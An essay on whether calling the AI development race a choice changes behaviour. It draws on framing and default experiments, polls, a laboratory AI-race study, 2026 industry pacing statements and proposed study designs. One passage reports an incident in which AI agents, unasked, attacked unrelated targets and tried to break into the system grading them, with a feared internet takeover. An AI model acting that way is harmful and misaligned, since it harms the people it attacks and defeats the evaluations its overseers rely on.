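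A developer or a government can also decide each year whether to wait another year, rather than choosing once between building now and never building. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year, and that the yearly risk of a civilisation-ending disaster from other causes is about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades, and warns supporters of a pause against demanding near-proof of safety before ending it. By the same reasoning, a developer who defends speed by pointing to the lives AI will save needs to explain why another year of safety work would reduce the risk by less than this threshold.

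## Does calling the race a choice change what people do?

Even if continuing the AI race is a choice, calling it one may not change what people do. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly by describing continued AI development to some people as a default and to others as a decision. The closest evidence comes from laboratory games, pension plans, opinion surveys and the events of 2026.

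Calling the race a choice might matter because people condemn harmful acts more than harmful omissions, so they might blame developers more for racing if they see it as a choice. It might also change what each developer expects its rivals to do, or persuade voters that a slowdown is possible and worth demanding.

People in the field already argue about how to describe the race. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, interviewed 57 AI professionals and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They identified three main debates about AI, one largely about whether to slow or speed up its development. They found that people use competing descriptions of AI to work out who is responsible for its effects.

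Legislators hear the same argument. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which industry witnesses often treated AI development as unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." The paper attributes his remark to a belief that technology is inevitable. But he may have judged only that a pause lacked support, and a senator who wanted a pause could have made the same forecast.

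### What a name can change

In 2004, the psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross published an experiment in which pairs of players faced a prisoner's dilemma for seven rounds. Some players heard it called the Community Game and others the Wall Street Game, but the rules and payoffs were identical. Cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher in the Community Game, according to a table of such studies in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023). People who knew the players had tried to predict who would cooperate, but they failed to do so and greatly underestimated the effect of the name.

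That result came from only 48 players, in 24 pairs. Later studies have mostly found smaller effects. Three of those in the table used a single round of a two-player game and compared a community name with a financial one. The gap was 18.5 points among 448 players, 10.7 points among 204, and 8.9 points in the opposite direction among 52. The average, weighted by number of players, is about 14 points. Studies that compared a name with no name found no statistically clear effect.

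In the study with 448 players, by Tore Ellingsen and colleagues, the game's name affected choices when both players chose at the same time, but not when one player could see the other's choice first. This suggests that the name changed what players expected from each other rather than their own preferences.

If so, calling the AI race a choice would matter most when a developer's decision depends on its guess about a rival. In the two-developer game with a disaster loss of L = 70, a developer does better by slowing down if the chance that its rival will slow down is above 43% (100/70 − 1). A description that raised its estimate of that chance from 35% to 50% would change its decision from racing to slowing down. At L = 30, the same rise would make no difference, because racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

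*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* also reports a new experiment, with 188 people in groups of four. Each person received 20 points and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each point a player gave left that player 0.6 points worse off and each of the other three 0.4 points better off. The experiment's title was Community Game, Wall Street Game, Environment Game or just Game.

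When people played once, they gave between 10.5 and 11.9 points on average, and the game's name made no clear difference. They then played ten more rounds, changing groups each time. Contributions started at similar levels, but in the Wall Street Game they fell from 10.5 points to 4.6. The ten-round average was 11.2 in the Community Game, 8.3 in the unnamed game and 7.4 in the Wall Street Game. Most of the effect came from people whom an earlier test had identified as cooperative. Their contributions fell from 76% of their points to 67% in the Community Game, and from 49% to 29% in the Wall Street Game.

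These differences are less certain than they look, because the main comparisons treat all the players as independent. Only two sessions used each name, and players met many of the same people again as the groups changed, so a few selfish players could have lowered contributions throughout a session. If the pattern is real, the name did little to start cooperation but helped it last. Calling the AI race a choice might then do more to sustain an agreement to slow down than to secure one.

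None of these experiments compared a default with a decision. "Race" is a competitive name, perhaps closer to "Wall Street Game" than to "Community Game". Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could push China into one.

Experiments on this kind of rivalry give mixed results. In GovAI's 2019 survey experiment *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, most messages about an AI arms race hardly changed Americans' views, although one cut agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, some participants read about an AI crisis with China and had to decide whether to order a military strike. They put the chance of a robust mutual pause in the next 100 years at 19%, compared with 13% among people who had not read the story. A frightening account of rivalry may therefore make cooperation seem more likely,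 but the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.040 for four questions combined).

### Defaults and required choices

Some experiments on group contributions have changed the default rather than the name, and their results are also mixed. Cappelletti, Mittone and Ploner (2014), in *Are default contributions sticky?*, found that people chose a suggested contribution significantly more often when it was the default. The effect did not seem to come mainly from people taking the default as advice or expecting others to follow it. In the experiments with names, by contrast, expectations seemed to explain most of the effect.

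Fosgaard and Piovesan (2015), in *Nudge for (the Public) Good*, asked people how much they would contribute to a public good, with default numbers already filled in on the screen. One group saw the numbers of someone who never contributes, and another saw those of someone who matches what others give. The vast majority changed the numbers, but the default still influenced what they entered. In a later game without the default, those who had seen the selfish numbers were also less cooperative than the other group. A selfish default may therefore affect people even if they reject it.

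A default can also change many individual decisions without changing the total. In *Defaults and Donations*, Altmann, Falk and colleagues (2014) varied the default gift on a charity website. The most common gift always matched the default, but total donations stayed the same, because some people gave more than they otherwise would have and others gave less. Similarly, one AI developer could speed up when another slows down.

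*When Lone Wolf Defectors Undermine the Power of the Opt-Out Default* points out that most experiments on defaults also have everyone choose at once. AI developers, by contrast, can watch and respond to each other. Citing earlier research, the paper reports that about 62% of people in such games cooperate more when others do, and about 19% are free riders. At that rate, about 56% of randomly formed groups of four would contain at least one free rider (1 − 0.813⁴), whose behaviour could gradually discourage the others from cooperating.

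Another approach is to require a decision instead of setting a default. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), Gabriel Carroll and colleagues studied an American company that at first required new employees to state within 30 days whether they wanted to join its retirement savings plan. It later switched to the usual arrangement, in which employees who did nothing stayed out. Three months after hiring, enrolment was 28 percentage points higher under the required choice. Under the usual arrangement, employees took about 30 months to reach the same level.

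The company required employees to choose, rather than just telling them that staying out was a choice. Members of Congress who are told that their inaction on AI is a decision can still continue it, whereas a rule requiring a recorded vote every year would force them to decide. The required choice probably worked because many employees wanted to save and kept putting it off. It would have less effect on an AI company that wants to race, because its executives already have to decide whether to approve each large training run, and they approve them.

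### A laboratory AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested choices closer to those that developers face. They had 338 participants race in pairs, with each participant choosing safe or unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a participant forward 1 step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but it raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last.

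The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A participant's actual risk was this maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they chose unsafe development. Someone in the 60% group who chose unsafe development half the time had a 30% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

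The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions made after the first round. The clearest was that participants tended to copy their rival's last choice. In the most detailed models, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival's last choice had been unsafe. If a participant had a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development after a safe choice by the rival, the chance after an unsafe choice would be about 65%.

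The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, participants who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development. But this effect was only just significant in one detailed model (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When participants had just chosen unsafe development and their rival had chosen safe, the same estimates imply that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe development again.

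The researchers looked for these patterns after their main predictions failed, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on them. Unsafe choices in the experiment put only the participant at risk, while a disaster with advanced AI would harm other people. Participants might have been more careful if their choices had endangered a bystander, or less careful if someone else had borne all the risk.

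All participants had the same kind of instructions, so the experiment cannot show how a different description would have affected their choices. But nobody could race by default, because everyone had to choose in every round. They still often chose unsafe development, even with a maximum risk of 90%. Making people aware that they have a choice is evidently not enough to stop them from racing.

If developers behave like these participants, seeing a rival slow down should influence them more than a new description of the race. A description might matter most at the beginning, before anyone has seen what a rival does. Its early influence could last, because participants who began with an unsafe choice tended to make more unsafe choices later, though this pattern was only marginally significant in the most detailed model.

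### What people say they want

Most Americans already tell pollsters they want AI to slow down, so calling the race a choice has limited room to change their stated opinion. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that in summer 2025, 67% of 1,509 adults favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, 16% opposed it, and 17% were unsure.

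A survey by the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, gave similar results. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development, 64% wanted an immediate pause, and only 5% wanted development to go as quickly as possible. Yet about half expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly with minimal safeguards, and the fuller analysis (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that most respondents believed superhuman AI would be built.

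People can therefore think AI development is inevitable and still tell pollsters they favour a pause. The belief may stop them from writing to a legislator or changing their vote, but these polls do not measure that.

Small changes in wording seem to make little difference. In April 2023, the polling firm YouGov asked three groups of Americans about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% with a plain question, 61% when the question first gave the supporters' case, and 60% when it gave both sides.

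The alternatives offered matter much more. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from a group that favours stronger regulation, describes a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters. When they had to choose between an outright ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban. When the choice was between a ban on more powerful AI and a less drastic option, only 21% chose the ban. A politician would be seriously mistaken to read the first figure as support for a ban, because many of those voters apparently wanted regulation and a ban was the only kind offered.

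Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, dealt with this problem by having people compare whole proposals. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of regulatory plans whose features the researchers varied at random. People chose plans that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than plans that put innovation first (roughly 56% versus 44%). Whether governments or companies were in charge made about a quarter as much difference. The preference for safety was statistically significant in every country except China, where it fell just short.

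Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach to AI fits public preferences less well than those of the other major powers, even among Americans. They also find that people with high incomes, higher education and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others. Most legislators belong to that group, which may explain a little of the gap between opinion and policy.

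A bigger reason is probably that people can tell a pollster AI should slow down without having to accept higher taxes, delayed medicines or a Chinese lead in exchange. Legislators may also reasonably think that few people will base their vote on the issue. Calling Congress's inaction a choice would narrow the gap only if voters then held members responsible for it.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that concern rises when the message is about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, while warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action. This suggests that if voters start to punish inaction, it will more likely be because of something that has happened to them than because of a new way of describing responsibility.

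### What happened in 2026

In 2026, many AI company leaders began to describe the pace of AI as something people could control. This was the closest thing to a real-world test of whether calling the race a choice changes what people do, but there was no comparison group and several other things changed at the same time.

The first big step was *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by employees of frontier developers. It said that society may need "the option to buy time" and that the tools for pacing the whole industry did not yet exist. In other words, the signatories wanted governments to help create a choice that no company had alone; they did not tell companies that they could stop. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

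The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, who have considerable power over how fast their own companies move. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, a reason that fits the experiments on names. Each company would then know that people at the others were worried too.

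On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing the rate at which companies improve their models, without halting training. The plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
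2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because of legal obstacles to coordination.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The third step covers agreements that vary widely in difficulty. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. He expected joint testing before release to be harder, and a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves to be harder still, although he argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage.

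Rival company heads responded within hours. Berkowitz recounts that Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct. Altman also promised to give outside evaluators similar access.

ABC News lists President Trump's pushback, profit and competition among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. It says his administration had encouraged the rivalry because it did not want to lose the country's edge over China. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, people would know that they wanted rules to suit themselves or were playing election politics.

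In late November, after the midterm elections, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. This too was a proposal for collective action and did not commit OpenAI to stop alone.

Sacks had a point in asking for conduct. The table separates what people said from what they promised and what they did.

| Event | Type | What it changes |
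|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Words | Nothing directly, since it asks the US government to act |
| Endorsements of Amodei's essay | Words | What each company can expect the others to say |
| The proposal by Altman and Brockman | Words | Nothing until other companies agree |
| Access for outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Commitment | What outsiders can check |
| The December accord on external auditors | Nonbinding commitment | What outsiders can check, once companies hire the auditors |
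| OpenAI's decision not to sell shares to the public in 2026 | Conduct | Pressure from investors, but not the pace of training |
| Anthropic's postponement of pre-training | Conduct | The start of one company's next large training run, by at least six weeks |

Evaluators and auditors could make a slowdown easier to sustain if rivals trust their reports, although they do not slow anything down by themselves. Participants in the laboratory race could see exactly what the other player had just done, but AI developers usually can't, and a company that wrongly suspects a rival of speeding up may speed up too.

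Anthropic's postponement is the only event in the table that directly slows the building of a model, and even that would be hard to detect in measurements of AI progress. If the best models' score on some measure of ability doubles every four months, a six-week delay would leave the score about 23% lower on any given date (1 − 2^(−1.5/4)). Ordinary differences between models could easily hide this.

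Progress could also speed up even if the companies were pacing it, since pacing only makes progress slower than it would otherwise have been. Amodei warned that it would still seem fast. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the speed of progress alone whether the promises had any effect. A company's records of what it had planned to train, and when, would be better evidence, and evaluators inside the company could see them.

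### Why the companies changed their message

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, and neither was about how people describe the race. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was an incident named partly after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks, without being asked, on targets unrelated to their task. They also tried to break into the system that was grading their work. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

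He also wrote that calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. So he had heard people say for three years that developers could stop, but by his own account it took new facts to persuade him. Although people do not always know or admit their real motives, this is some evidence that describing the race as a choice did not change his mind.

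Research by the polling firm Engagious suggests that the Hugging Face incident persuaded the public too. In July 2026, the firm showed focus groups a script in which Musk, Altman and Amodei warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the incident, and Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a sizable persuasive effect. But the August groups contained different people and the firm had changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not explain the whole effect.

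Commercial and political interests may also explain the endorsements. Berkowitz notes that they came 51 days before the midterm elections, when legislators had begun to think a crackdown on AI would win votes, and suggests that supporting safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Rules that bind everyone can also suit the leading companies, because they can better afford to comply than their rivals.

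This explanation predicts that companies will support shared rules and avoid any burden that falls only on them. The endorsements fit this well, but Anthropic's postponement fits less well, since rivals were free to continue training. The proposal by Altman and Brockman also came too late to influence the midterms, although the new Congress could still pass a law.

The speed of the endorsements is the best evidence that words made a difference. By 12 September, the industry already knew about the incident and the faster progress. The new development that day was a public call for a slower pace from Amodei, the head of a leading company, who promised something in return. Musk agreed about an hour later. One would expect such quick agreement if each company head had been waiting for another to speak first, but also if they did not want to look reckless beside Amodei and had little to lose by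 agreeing.

All these causes fall within about three months, so the order of events cannot separate their effects. They probably worked together. An incident may have made people willing to listen, while Amodei's essay gave rivals something to agree with. If so, calling the race a choice may help once people are alarmed but do little before then.

### How to test the claim directly

Researchers could test the claim with a survey and a game. Existing message experiments are useful models, but they change too much at once. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes tests of messages about AI bias on 7,867 American adults. One message mentioned "collective decisions" about AI, but it also promised a better future and criticised corporate profit. The control group read no message. A difference between the groups could therefore come from any part of the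 message, or just from reading about AI for 30 seconds.

In a better survey, everyone would read the same facts about AI's benefits and risks, followed by one of three sentences:

- Default version: "AI companies will train more powerful models next year unless someone stops them."
- Decision version: "AI companies will decide whether to train more powerful models next year."
- Neutral version: "AI companies plan to train more powerful models next year."

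The default version makes training sound more certain, which could affect people for reasons unrelated to choice. To prevent this, the researchers should give everyone the same estimate of how likely the training is. They could then ask whether people support slowing AI development, using the 2023 survey questions analysed in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025). In that paper, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues found that trust in government and perceived risk both predict support for slowing development. Further questions would cover who is responsible for the pace of AI, whether a slowdown is possible, and whether rival companies would join one.

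The survey should also measure behaviour. Participants could receive an extra $5 and have the option to give some of it to a group campaigning for slower AI or to one campaigning for faster AI. They could also message their representative in Congress.

If 65% of people support a slowdown after reading the neutral version, the researchers would need about 1,370 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. If they found no difference, the margin of error would be about 3.6 points, small enough to rule out a 5-point effect. Fewer people would send messages to Congress, and detecting a rise from 5% to 7% in the share who do would take about 2,200 people in each group.

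The game could adapt the race that Fernández Domingos and Han used, with a bystander who loses money if unsafe development leads to a setback. It would vary the rule and the description separately:

| | Text says the race continues unless you step back | Text says you decide whether to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe development repeats unless the player changes it | Default in both rule and words | Default in rule only |
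| The player must choose in every round | Default in words only | Choice in both rule and words |

This would show whether requiring people to choose matters more than telling them they have a choice, as the pension evidence suggests. The main outcome should be the first move, because later moves depend on what the rival does. If half of the players start with unsafe development, detecting a fall to 40% would take about 770 participants in total, more than twice as many as in the 2026 experiment.

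Before each round, players would also guess what their rival would do and earn money for being right. In another version, one player would see the other's move before choosing. If the description works by changing expectations, it should have little or no effect on the player who moves second, as in Ellingsen's experiment. If it still affects that player, it must be changing something else, such as how responsible players feel for the harm.

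Students and survey volunteers may respond differently from people who make AI policy. Researchers could run a trial with the more than 7,000 state legislators in the United States, sending some a briefing that calls the lack of an AI law a default and others a briefing that calls it a decision. They could then count how many in each group ask for a meeting or sponsor a bill. But legislators in the same chamber talk to each other, so everyone in a chamber should receive the same version. That would leave only 99 chambers to compare, so the trial could detect only a large effect.
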